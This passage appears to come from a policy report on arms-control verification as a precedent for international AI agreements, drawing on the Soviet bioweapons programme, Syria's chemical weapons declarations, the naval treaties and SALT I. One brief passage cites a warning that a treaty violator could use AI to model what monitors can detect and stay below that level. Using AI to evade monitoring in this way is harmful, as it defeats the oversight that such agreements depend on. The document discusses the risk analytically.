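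Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the expansion mainly to two men, General Yefim Smirnov and Yuri Ovchinnikov. Smirnov had run the military side of the programme since the 1950s and believed in it. Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist, saw that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and then Khrushchev to suppress genetics, and the field had lost a generation of scientists. He concluded that the quickest way to get money for modern biology was to present it as a weapon. He reportedly said that party leaders would not fund ten new medicines, and added, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal, though nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the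 programme's most influential backer.

In the late 1960s Smirnov had opponents in the defence ministry who thought that the germ programme was achieving little and that the growing nuclear arsenal made it unnecessary. Officials in Washington reasoned similarly, and Zilinskas suggests that the American decision to end its own programme may have strengthened the opponents' case. Smirnov probably answered that the Americans had lied and had moved their work to companies and universities, which nobody in the ministry could easily disprove.

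Many people in the Soviet programme believed that the United States was still developing germ weapons. Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings that taught this and said the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same, though some found the briefings crude. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet military intelligence also often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money for their projects.

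The United States had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

Specialists have described the effect of these messages differently over time. As Bangor Daily News (2012) reported, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their joint history that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme. Two years later Leitenberg concluded, from interviews with former officials and senior scientists, that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The surviving Central Committee papers never mention the deception, but they date from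 1986 to 1992, at least 15 years after the decision, so the omission is only weak support for his conclusion. Leitenberg also notes that Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American work was being done.

The staff probably held the belief sincerely, and it was probably useful to their superiors. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the United States had stopped its program. He also cites a remark attributed to Brezhnev in 1971, that Moscow would go along with the capitalists for a while but keep up its "massive military programs". If Brezhnev meant it, proof of American honesty might not have changed his mind. Inspections could still have mattered at a lower level, by giving Smirnov's opponents stronger evidence than Nixon's word.

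Dodge and Hochberg's other claim, that the honest side ends up at a disadvantage, is harder to support here. The United States gave up its weapons before there was a treaty to sign, so the treaty did not disarm it. American intelligence on Soviet germ weapons was "relatively thin" even before 1972, according to the 2012 history, so it is difficult to blame the treaty for the poor intelligence afterwards. The Soviet Union did learn a great deal about engineered pathogens that American weapons scientists did not, but no known evidence shows that it gained any concession or military success as a result.

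### Yellow rain

Without inspectors, members also had no way to clear a country accused of cheating. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos, many of whom had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War, had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell like rain, followed by sickness and death. The American government later extended the charge to Afghanistan and put total deaths at more than 10,000. If the charge was true, the Soviet Union had broken both the convention and the Geneva Protocol.

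The first physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia, in which an American university laboratory had found the toxins. The governments concerned would not let a UN team into Laos, Cambodia or Afghanistan to investigate, so the team interviewed refugees in neighbouring countries. In 1982 it reported that it could neither prove the allegations nor dismiss the circumstantial evidence for them.

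Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several colleagues proposed instead that the yellow spots were bee droppings. The spots consisted largely of pollen that bees had already digested. Wild honeybees in the region fly out in swarms to defecate, and Meselson's team was caught in a shower of droppings in Thailand in 1984. Meanwhile, American and British government laboratories tested many more samples and failed to confirm the toxins.

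Most scientists who have studied the case now doubt that any attack with toxins took place. But bees do not explain why refugees reported deaths, and some refugees may have suffered another kind of attack or ordinary disease. The United States has never withdrawn the charge. Prompt access to the villages, with fresh samples and medical examinations, might have settled the matter in weeks.

A mistaken accusation does more harm when a government acts on it. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons production. Lewis describes the suspected weapons as biological, but the American government said at the time that the soil contained an ingredient of nerve gas, which is a chemical weapon. The convention gives nobody the job of finding out which alarms are false, and the worked example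 in the last section showed that even a low rate of false alarms makes an agreement much harder to keep.

Yellow rain did lead to one improvement. During the 1980s, UN members authorised the secretary-general to investigate reports that someone had used chemical or biological weapons. That authority covers only alleged use, so it does not extend to a programme like the Soviet one, which produced weapons and never used them in war.

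### Four decades of trying to add checks

As a first step, members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year. The forms for these confidence-building measures now cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, past weapons work and vaccine plants, among other things. Nobody checks whether the answers are true. Only slightly more than half of the members submit the forms, and many of the reports are open only to other governments.

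Honest governments also leave things out of their declarations. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret biodefence projects that the United States had not declared. One involved building a germ bomblet, based on a Soviet design, to study the threat. The Bush administration said the work was defensive and legal. Several international lawyers disagreed, because the treaty has no exception for weapons built for defensive research.

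In 1991, members began a more ambitious effort by setting up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. The experts assessed 21 measures, from reading scientific journals and satellite images to taking samples inside a plant and stationing monitors there permanently. For each measure, they considered whether inspectors could use it to distinguish banned work from permitted work, how much it would cost, and what commercial secrets it would expose. In 1993 they reported that some of the measures would strengthen the treaty and could increase confidence "to varying degrees", but they did not promise that any combination would reliably detect cheating.

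Negotiators then met 24 times between 1995 and 2001 to draft a binding protocol. It would have created an international organisation whose inspectors regularly visited declared sites and could investigate suspicious ones. Governments disagreed about how far the visits should go and about export controls. In March 2001 the chairman circulated a 210-page compromise. That July the Bush administration rejected both the text and the whole approach behind it, arguing that the protocol would not improve compliance and would put American security and trade secrets at risk. Meselson and other critics replied that this was a strange position for a government warning the world about germ weapons in Iraq.

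The model in the previous section explains why both sides had a point. A few visits a year to declared laboratories would probably not have exposed a programme hidden in undeclared ones. Visits thorough enough to expose it would also have revealed a good deal about biodefence work and valuable drugs. Even the minimum useful inspection was therefore more than the United States could comfortably accept. The critics could fairly answer that investigators with a right of entry might have settled disputes like the one over yellow rain, even if they never found a secret laboratory.

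Members made little progress on the subject until December 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Dando and Whitby (2024) quote the president of the conference that created the group as saying that "No issue would be off the table", including verification and binding measures.

President Trump raised the subject again in September 2025, when he unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system" (Fluegel, 2025). *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, published at Georgetown University, points out that such a system cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, but could help them collect, compare and interpret the information they already share. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025),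 in *Artificial Intelligence*, propose more active uses, such as scanning genetic data for signs of engineered organisms. In the second part of that article, DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025) warn that a violator could use AI to model what monitors can detect and then stay below that level.

AI software that compared Soviet publications, purchases and disease reports could perhaps have pointed to Biopreparat earlier. But it could not have given anyone access to closed military laboratories, which Western governments failed to get even when they had defectors to tell them where to look.

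By late 2026 the working group had nearly run out of time, with only five days left for negotiation after its August session. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, followed that session. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress on a body to review new science, but deep disagreement over transfer controls. Some governments wanted easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse transfers. A similar dispute over exports helped hold up the protocol in the 1990s.

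The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video address, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the group to agree on its report that week. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he complained the treaty still has no way to verify compliance. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, delegates were discussing "a path towards" stronger compliance and verification, and any recommendations would go to a review conference in 2027. Even full agreement in Geneva would therefore only start a new negotiation about checks.

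### What the ban achieved

By May 2025 the treaty had 189 members, slightly fewer than the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons. No government now says that it has or wants biological weapons, or that using them would be legitimate. In 1938, by contrast, the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said in a speech that his country was "fully prepared" to use germ weapons against an aggressor that used them first.

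It is hard to say how much of the change is due to the treaty. Germ warfare was already disreputable in 1938. Voroshilov's own colleagues thought the speech a serious blunder, because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons. The United States closed its programme, the other large one of the Cold War, before the treaty existed. Iraq signed the treaty in 1972 and began turning anthrax and botulinum toxin into weapons in about 1985. It ratified the treaty only in 1991, as a condition of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. Germ weapons are also hard to use, as Lewis points out, which gives states a reason for restraint that has nothing to do with law.

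The treaty's clearest achievement was to make possession of biological weapons illegal. The Geneva Protocol banned only their use, so without the convention the Soviet Union could have answered the protests of 1990 by saying that it was free to make them. Instead, Gorbachev had to deny that the programme existed, and Yeltsin had to admit to it and promise to end it. Yeltsin largely failed to keep that promise, but Western governments could hold him to the treaty's standard.

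Illegality may also have made the weapons less useful to their owners. Zilinskas reports that the Soviet biological weapons programme was more secret than the nuclear one because it was about to become unlawful. In a large set of interviews recorded in the early 1990s, senior Soviet military planners never mentioned biological weapons, which Zilinskas attributes to secrecy so tight that very few people on the General Staff knew of them. A state can't train its army widely with a weapon that most of its military planners don't know about, or threaten anyone with a weapon it denies having. But the secrecy also made the programme harder for outsiders to find.

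The treaty gives little support to the hope that weak agreements acquire better checks over time. After half a century, it has only voluntary reporting forms and a working group. It did lead to a stronger agreement on chemical weapons, because it committed its members to negotiate a ban on them, and the treaty that followed in 1993 has inspectors.

### The treaty as a precedent for AI

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent scientists, former officials and others published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for. Its supporting material cites the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate despite distrust, since they negotiated it at the height of the Cold War. A reader objected that the Soviet Union had cheated from the beginning. One organiser replied that they knew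 this and that the call mentions verification and enforcement for that reason, and added that an AI inspectorate modelled on the UN's nuclear agency would help a great deal.

Giving that answer means conceding most of the objection. The convention is good evidence that hostile governments can agree on a text, but the organisers want an agreement with inspectors, and the convention also shows how long governments can refuse them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the same history as a warning, noting that the treaty relies on promises and voluntary exchanges of information and that the Soviet breach stayed secret until defectors revealed it.

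Lewis doubts that the political conditions for an AI agreement exist. He argues that the leaders who made the Cold War treaties remembered the Second World War, had lived through the Cuban Missile Crisis and feared the same catastrophe. In his view, China and Russia show no comparable wish to discuss the risks of AI seriously with the United States. He also warns that China may negotiate to slow American progress, since in past talks on conventional weapons it proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. On AI and biological weapons, he would ask what the existing convention needs before drafting anything new.

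The United States could sign the convention without inspectors because it had already decided that germ weapons were not worth having. No major power has decided that about advanced AI, which further weakens the convention as a precedent. A similar promise is more plausible for particular uses of AI that governments already regard as useless or too dangerous, such as building an engineered pathogen, which the convention already forbids. The temptation to break an unverified ban would be much greater for a capability that armies and companies badly want than Nixon thought it was for germ weapons.

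It took little to tempt Ovchinnikov and Smirnov, who had their own reasons to want the programme and needed only a plausible story about what the Americans were doing. AI developers and defence ministries will include people with similar motives. Under an agreement without checks, their colleagues would have little evidence to counter such stories about a rival.

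## Syria's chemical weapons declarations: inspections that began from a false account

Unlike the ban on germ weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which nearly every state has joined, has inspectors. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes in all, including Syria's. But Syria had not declared everything, and its air force dropped sarin and chlorine on its own towns for years after it joined.

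### How the convention's inspections work

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it owns, along with the sites where it made and stored them. Inspectors visit those sites, compare what they find with the declaration and seal the stocks. The state must then destroy the weapons while inspectors watch.

Inspectors also routinely visit chemical plants. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, according to how useful they are as weapons and how much industry needs them. Plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts must report to the OPCW and admit inspectors. The ban depends on purpose, as it does for germs, so it covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon. Chlorine is on none of the lists because waterworks and factories need it, but filling a bomb with it is illegal.

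Routine visits test whether the items in a state's declaration exist and match their description. They reveal much less about whether the state left anything out.

The convention provides challenge inspections for places a state has left out of its declaration. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory, and the other member can't refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover equipment unrelated to the suspicion. Negotiators intended this arrangement, called managed access, as a compromise between transparency and security.

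No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The accuser would have to show some of its evidence, which might expose its spies. The accused state could have as much as two days' warning before inspectors reached the site's perimeter, enough time to truck shells elsewhere and then cite a clean report as proof of compliance. Governments also fear retaliation, since the United States and others have defence laboratories that a rival might ask to see. The first request will also look more hostile the longer members go without making one. Members have mostly settled for quiet consultations, which carry fewer of these risks.

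### What Syria declared and gave up

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. American intelligence estimated that more than 1,000 people died, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*. The Syrian government blamed the rebels, and President Obama threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its arsenal, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September.

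The plan was much stricter than the convention's ordinary rules. The UN Security Council ordered Syria to give inspectors immediate access to any site. The OPCW's Executive Council authorised them to visit any place that another member linked to the weapons programme, unless the head of the OPCW thought the visit was unwarranted. On paper, inspectors in Syria already had most of the powers that a challenge inspection would have given them.

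Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and some 1,200 empty munitions. Most of the chemicals were precursors, ingredients that Syrian forces mixed to make sarin shortly before using it. By the end of October 2013, inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 sites on the original declaration. Fighting kept them away from the other two. Because they couldn't reach one of these, near Aleppo, they gave Syrian staff a sealed camera that recorded its location.

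Because Syria was at war, other governments removed most of the chemicals by sea. The last shipment left in June 2014. An American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material in the Mediterranean, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest by January 2016. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals removed in 2014 have been destroyed, and that inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared. Inspectors were able to check the declared stock about as well as anyone could have hoped during a civil war.

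### How the gaps came to light

The OPCW doubted almost from the start that the declaration was complete. In 2014 it set up a group of specialists, the Declaration Assessment Team, to question Syrian officials about it. Syria responded by amending the declaration more than a dozen times. An amendment in 2014 added a plant that had made the poison ricin.

Much of the team's work resembled an audit. The amount a state made or bought, minus the amount it used up or destroyed, should equal the amount it hands over. Suppose a state says it made 100 tonnes of a precursor, used 30 in tests and surrendered the remaining 70. Inspectors can weigh the 70, but they have to rely on the state's own records for the 30. If the tests used only 10 tonnes, the state can hide the other 20 by claiming that the tests used 30.

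Syria often failed to produce original records that would have settled such questions. Munitions were especially hard to verify. Reuters reported in 2017 that Syria claimed it had converted about 2,000 chemical bomb casings into conventional weapons and had either used or destroyed them. Inspectors could not confirm this because, by Syria's account, none of the casings remained.

By early 2015, inspectors had found traces of the nerve agents sarin and VX in samples from a military research site that Syria had not declared as part of its programme. In 2020, samples from large storage containers contained an undeclared warfare agent. The team also concluded that one declared factory, which Syria said had never produced weapons, had in fact produced nerve agents or loaded them into munitions. Inspectors would have missed this if they had only confirmed that the factory existed and had been destroyed.

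The case against Syria rested on laboratory results that contradicted its own written account. Syria also obstructed inspectors, but obstruction alone had misled American officials about Iraq.

Since 2014 the OPCW has raised 26 issues with Syria's declaration, of which it had resolved seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unaccounted-for warfare agents and munitions.

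### The later attacks and the loss of voting rights

In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN–OPCW investigation to find out who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The investigation blamed the government for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

The declared stockpile helped investigators trace the sarin used in Khan Shaykhun. Laboratories had samples of the main sarin precursor that Syria surrendered in 2014, and the sarin from the town contained the same unusual impurities. The investigators concluded that its makers had most likely used precursor from Syria's original stock. Without the earlier disarmament, they would have had no sample from a known Syrian source to compare with the sarin.

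Russia, Syria's ally, blocked the renewal of the joint investigation in November 2017. Seven months later, OPCW members voted to let the organisation name perpetrators itself. Its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for two sarin attacks and a chlorine attack on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, and for a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* reports that Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that Syria had used chemical weapons.

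In July 2020, after the Ltamenah findings, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, identify the facilities behind those attacks and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the members suspended its rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW. Newsday reported that they had never done this to any member before.

The suspension had little visible effect. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) describes how the government took months to answer a request for talks and then refused a visa to an expert it had admitted many times before. It had also moved two gas cylinders, evidence from Douma, without the OPCW's permission, and said an Israeli air strike had since destroyed them.

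Stronger penalties were available in principle. The Security Council had warned in 2013 that it would impose measures if Syria broke the agreement, but Russia and China vetoed proposed sanctions in February 2017. The United States bombed a Syrian air base after Khan Shaykhun, and struck again with Britain and France after Douma. By then inspectors had detected the cheating and most governments had judged Syria to be in violation, so the weak point was enforcement.

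### What inspectors have found since December 2024

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW back. Inspectors started looking for the rest of the programme in March 2025. They had a list of 26 declared locations and information pointing to more than 100 others.

According to the OPCW, buried barrels yielded one chemical warfare agent in August 2025 and a second in January 2026. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after the Syrian authorities had reported them, and the army opened an investigation. Security threats then forced inspectors to leave Syria in March 2026. They returned in April, and in May they found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared sites in the centre and along the northern coast.

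Some of these munitions were of types Syria had used in its attacks. At a Security Council meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the American delegate described M4000 bombs like the ones dropped on Khan Shaykhun and rockets like those fired at Ghouta. The bombs and rockets that Syria was preparing to destroy were empty, so although they prove that the old government kept the means of delivering chemical weapons, they don't show how much agent it kept.

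Syria amended its declaration again in June 2026, this time voluntarily. The table compares the old government's declarations with what has emerged since.

| | Declared under Assad | Found or suspected since |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | About 1,300 tonnes, all destroyed | Warfare agents in buried barrels and a nerve-agent ingredient; total unknown |
| Production facilities | 27, all destroyed | One more, declared in June 2026 |
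| Munitions | About 1,200, all empty and all destroyed | Dozens, including 42 bombs destroyed in August 2026 |
| Locations | 26 | More than 100 suspected |

The 42 bombs were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction inspectors had verified since 2014. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, an article for Syria's state news agency, that in early November a team also identified what it believes is equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Later that month, Syria's emergencies minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*).

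Governments disagree about how much remains. At a Security Council meeting in June, reported in the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*, the French delegate said the discovery was "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of the hidden programme. China wanted the Council to close the matter quickly. Russia said that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and that someone needed to check its findings. The new Syrian government seems to have little reason to go along with fabricated findings, although it gains from blaming its predecessor. Its specialists took a leading part in the search, and it has since declared and destroyed some of what they found.

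The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July 2026. The original terms required Syria to complete every step that the Executive Council had demanded in 2020 before regaining them, and in late May the OPCW reported that Syria had completed none. But in November 2025 members had authorised the Council to restore the rights in light of "any progress made", adding that the decision set no precedent. Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 67 states sponsored the July decision and that the Council adopted it by consensus. Syria's government was helping to find the weapons, and insisting on the original terms would have punished it for them.

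Even with that help, the search has been slow and expensive. Inspectors took about 17 months after Assad's fall to find the bombs. Experts quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) warn that more weapons may still be buried or within reach of thieves. Governments gave about €48 million in 2013 and 2014 to the OPCW's fund for destroying the declared stockpile. They have given or pledged €64.3 million for the OPCW's later missions in Syria, which also investigate attacks.

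### Did the agreement disarm Syria or protect its government?

Nobody can calculate what share of the arsenal the agreement removed, because Syria lied about the total. But before Syria declared anything, American and French intelligence estimated the stock at around 1,000 tonnes, and Syria then handed over more than that. Unless both estimates were far too low, most of the arsenal by weight is gone.

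However, weight is a poor measure of the remaining danger. UN investigators who examined a rocket from Ghouta estimated that its warhead held about 56 litres. If Syria had kept sarin equal to 1% of the tonnage it declared, those 13 tonnes would fill roughly 200 such rockets, enough for a government to terrorise one town at a time.

The Syrian government's behaviour did change after 2013. Most of the later attacks that investigators attributed to it used chlorine, which is much less deadly than sarin, and none killed nearly as many people as the attack on Ghouta. A shortage of nerve agent could explain this, but so could fear of American missiles, and the known evidence can't separate the two. The benefit of keeping the chemicals from Islamic State is clearer. The group overran much of eastern Syria in 2014 and used mustard gas the following year, and it would have had a good chance of capturing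 some of the stockpile if it had still been spread around the country.

Critics reply that the agreement gave Assad cover. He escaped air strikes by signing it, and for months other governments needed his cooperation to get the chemicals out. US officials also overstated what the agreement had achieved. In July 2014 John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said that the deal had got "100 percent" of the chemical weapons out of Syria. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, said much the same in January 2017, less than three months before Khan Shaykhun. The OPCW had never confirmed that the declaration was complete, and inspectors had been raising problems with it for more than two years. This is a fair example of lulling, at least in what officials told the public.

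The criticism is less convincing about the strikes that the agreement replaced. Obama had threatened only limited strikes, and bombing the stockpile itself could have spread poison over the surrounding area. Britain's Parliament had already voted against taking part, and the US Congress seemed likely to do the same. Without the agreement, Assad would probably have kept the whole arsenal and might have escaped the strikes anyway. His membership of the convention also did not prevent the strikes of 2017 and 2018. His main protection at the Security Council was Russia's veto, which did not depend on the agreement.

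Syria's cheating also did a different kind of harm from the one Dodge and Hochberg fear. The United States gave up no weapons under the agreement, so it lost credibility but no military advantage. The deception harmed Syrian civilians. They were still probably safer with the agreement than without it, though far less safe than Kerry's claim implied.

### Why completeness is harder to check than correctness

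Inspectors can check whether a long list is correct by sampling it. If one entry in ten is false, checking 29 entries at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. Inspectors can't sample what a state has left out, because they have no list of it. If a hidden store is at one of 100 equally likely suspected sites, visiting 29 of them gives only a 29% chance of finding it, and the chance is lower if the store might be somewhere else.

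More visits are therefore a poor substitute for better information about where to look. The inspectors who found the bombs in May 2026 had captured documents, interviews with people who had worked in the programme, and the help of a government that wanted the weapons found. Their predecessors had very little of this, and their broad rights of access were much less useful because they didn't know which sites to inspect.

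Inspectors can show that a declaration is false by finding one contradiction, but no number of visits without one can prove that it is complete. So a detailed declaration is useful even when they cannot search the whole country. A government that lies has to invent figures for purchases, production, tests and disposal that agree with one another and with the residue in its tanks and pipes. Syria failed to do this, and the OPCW found serious gaps within about a year and a half of Syria joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union never had to give inspectors an account of its germ programme that they could test in this way, and Western governments waited 14 years for a defector to describe it.

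Inspectors who know that an account is false still have to work out what is missing. Records that the suspected state doesn't control are especially useful because the state can't rewrite them. A foreign supplier's sales figures can show how much of a precursor a country bought. Sales figures could also help reveal undeclared AI chips, although chips, unlike chemicals, leave no residue in the soil for inspectors to find.

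## Naval and nuclear limits checked without inspectors

Rival powers have several times limited large weapons such as battleships without inspecting one another. A battleship takes years to build and fills a dry dock, so spies can find one far more easily than the OPCW's inspectors could find Syria's hidden chemical bombs. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union also tried to limit some of their smallest nuclear weapons without inspections.

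### The naval treaties, 1922–1936

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the five leading naval powers capped the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers, which dominated fleets at the time. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches, and the five powers mostly stopped building battleships for ten years. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number, so the navies competed to build cruisers of that size. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in London to cap cruisers, destroyers and submarines too.

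Each government had to tell the others when it laid down a capital ship and how big the ship would be, but nobody had the right to check. Coe and Vaynman show that officials thought inspection unnecessary. Yards built large ships in the open, where spies and reporters could watch them, and a rival had years to respond before a ship was finished. The British Admiralty wrote that "there can be no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships and the size of their guns. It accepted that spies would miss a small excess in tonnage, but thought this unimportant because they would notice a large one.

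Some navies did cheat on a small scale by building cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed. Italy's four Zara-class cruisers were each roughly 1,500 tons over the limit, a combined excess of less than the weight of one additional cruiser. Britain discovered this by luck in 1936, when an explosion damaged one of them, the *Gorizia*, and it put into the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs. The discovery had little consequence. Japan also understated the weight of several cruisers.

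Japan did far more damage to the treaties by leaving them. Its naval officers had long resented being allowed only three tons for every five of America's. In December 1934, after Britain and the United States refused it parity, Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. In 1937 it laid down the first of two battleships of about 63,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Each exceeded the old cap by about 28,000 tons, more than four times the combined excess of the Italian cruisers, but was legal because Japan was no longer bound by the treaties.

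Japan had also prepared for this while still a member. It designed its Mogami-class cruisers so that it could later replace their 6-inch guns with 8-inch ones, and it built support ships that it could convert to aircraft carriers. It made both changes after the treaties ended. Japan hid the size of its new battleships behind screens. Western navies knew that it was building something large but badly underestimated both the hulls and the guns. The Admiralty's confidence was therefore only partly justified. When Japan refused in 1938 to say that it was staying within 35,000 tons, Britain, France and the United States raised their own limit to 45,000.

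The notice period gave the other powers time to rearm, but the United States started from behind because it had built well below its limits for most of the treaty's life. Congress did not authorise a fleet of full treaty size until 1934. The treaty seems to have lulled the United States, though the Depression and Congress's reluctance to pay for ships explain much of the shortfall.

The naval treaties did not limit armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman describe how negotiators despaired of telling airliner factories from bomber factories, or of counting soldiers in countries where conscription had trained most of the men. Intrusive inspections could have done both. Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and British and French officials thought this had worked. France wanted similar inspections for any limit on air or ground forces, but Britain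 and the United States opposed them. American officials feared that inspections would show Japan how weakly they had defended the Philippines. The great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade but kept competing in other weapons.

### SALT I and what satellites could count

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their strategic missiles and bombers, but the talks failed. In 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, which did not provide for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which had greatly improved each side's view of the other's forces.

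The freeze on land-based missile launchers left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with about 1,618. The Soviet figure is an American count, because the text gave none. The ceilings for submarine missiles were 710 launch tubes for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators used American numbers to discuss their own forces, and a Soviet general reportedly asked an American delegate not to share such details with the civilians on the Soviet team. The agreement did not require the Soviet Union to declare anything that American satellites had not already found.

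Launchers were a sensible thing to count because they are hard to hide. A missile silo is a large concrete structure that takes many months to build, and a missile submarine spends even longer in a known shipyard. Warheads are harder to count, because one fits in a truck and satellites can't show how many are under a missile's nose cone.

The choice also suited American generals. From 1970 the United States was fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, which the Soviet Union could not yet do. The American negotiators offered to ban such missiles only with on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union was bound to refuse. The Soviet Union offered to ban their production but still allow flight tests. This would have let it catch up, and the Americans thought they could not check a production ban. With neither ban agreed, each side more than doubled its strategic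 warheads during the 1970s while keeping within the limits on launchers.

SALT I also had a commission where each side could ask about the other's activities. In 1973 American satellites found Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design. Soviet officials said they were launch-control bunkers, and after watching them for several years the United States agreed. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that American crews put over missile silos during upgrades, and the United States made the shelters smaller. Neither suspicion became a formal accusation, because the commission let both governments investigate a suspicion before it could end the agreement.

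Satellites also exposed the clearest Soviet breach of the companion treaty on missile defence, a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the violation did not end the treaty. The superpowers negotiated the 1987 ban on medium-range missiles before they settled the dispute in 1989. The United States could wait because the radar gave the Soviet Union no sudden advantage.

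The missile-defence treaty ended in 2002 when the United States withdrew, although Russia was complying. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, observes that Russia has tended to cheat on arms agreements and the United States to leave them. This fits Dodge and Hochberg's claim that authoritarian governments break their promises. It fits the other half of their argument, about democracies, badly, because a democracy can obey a treaty and still leave when the treaty becomes inconvenient.

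SALT I is better evidence than the Biological Weapons Convention that weak agreements can lead to stronger ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest nuclear monitoring systems all followed weaker ones, and the superpowers accepted inspections for medium-range missiles before long-range ones. But this sequence doesn't prove that the early treaties caused the later ones. Egel and Vaynman attribute part of the change to Soviet leaders deciding in the mid-1980s that they needed less secrecy than their predecessors had believed.

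### The matching withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,150 weapons. It would also take short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Eight days later, Gorbachev promised to destroy the Soviet army's nuclear shells, mines and short-range missile warheads. He also promised to remove short-range nuclear weapons from ships and put air-defence warheads in storage. In January 1992, Yeltsin added that Russia would destroy a third of its short-range naval weapons, half of its air-defence warheads and half of the short-range weapons for its aircraft.

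The American and Soviet governments signed nothing and set up no checks. The START treaty had taken nine years to negotiate, and Bush was in a hurry. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and thousands of short-range nuclear warheads were spread across republics that were about to become independent. By May 1992 the Russian army had brought those warheads back to Russia.

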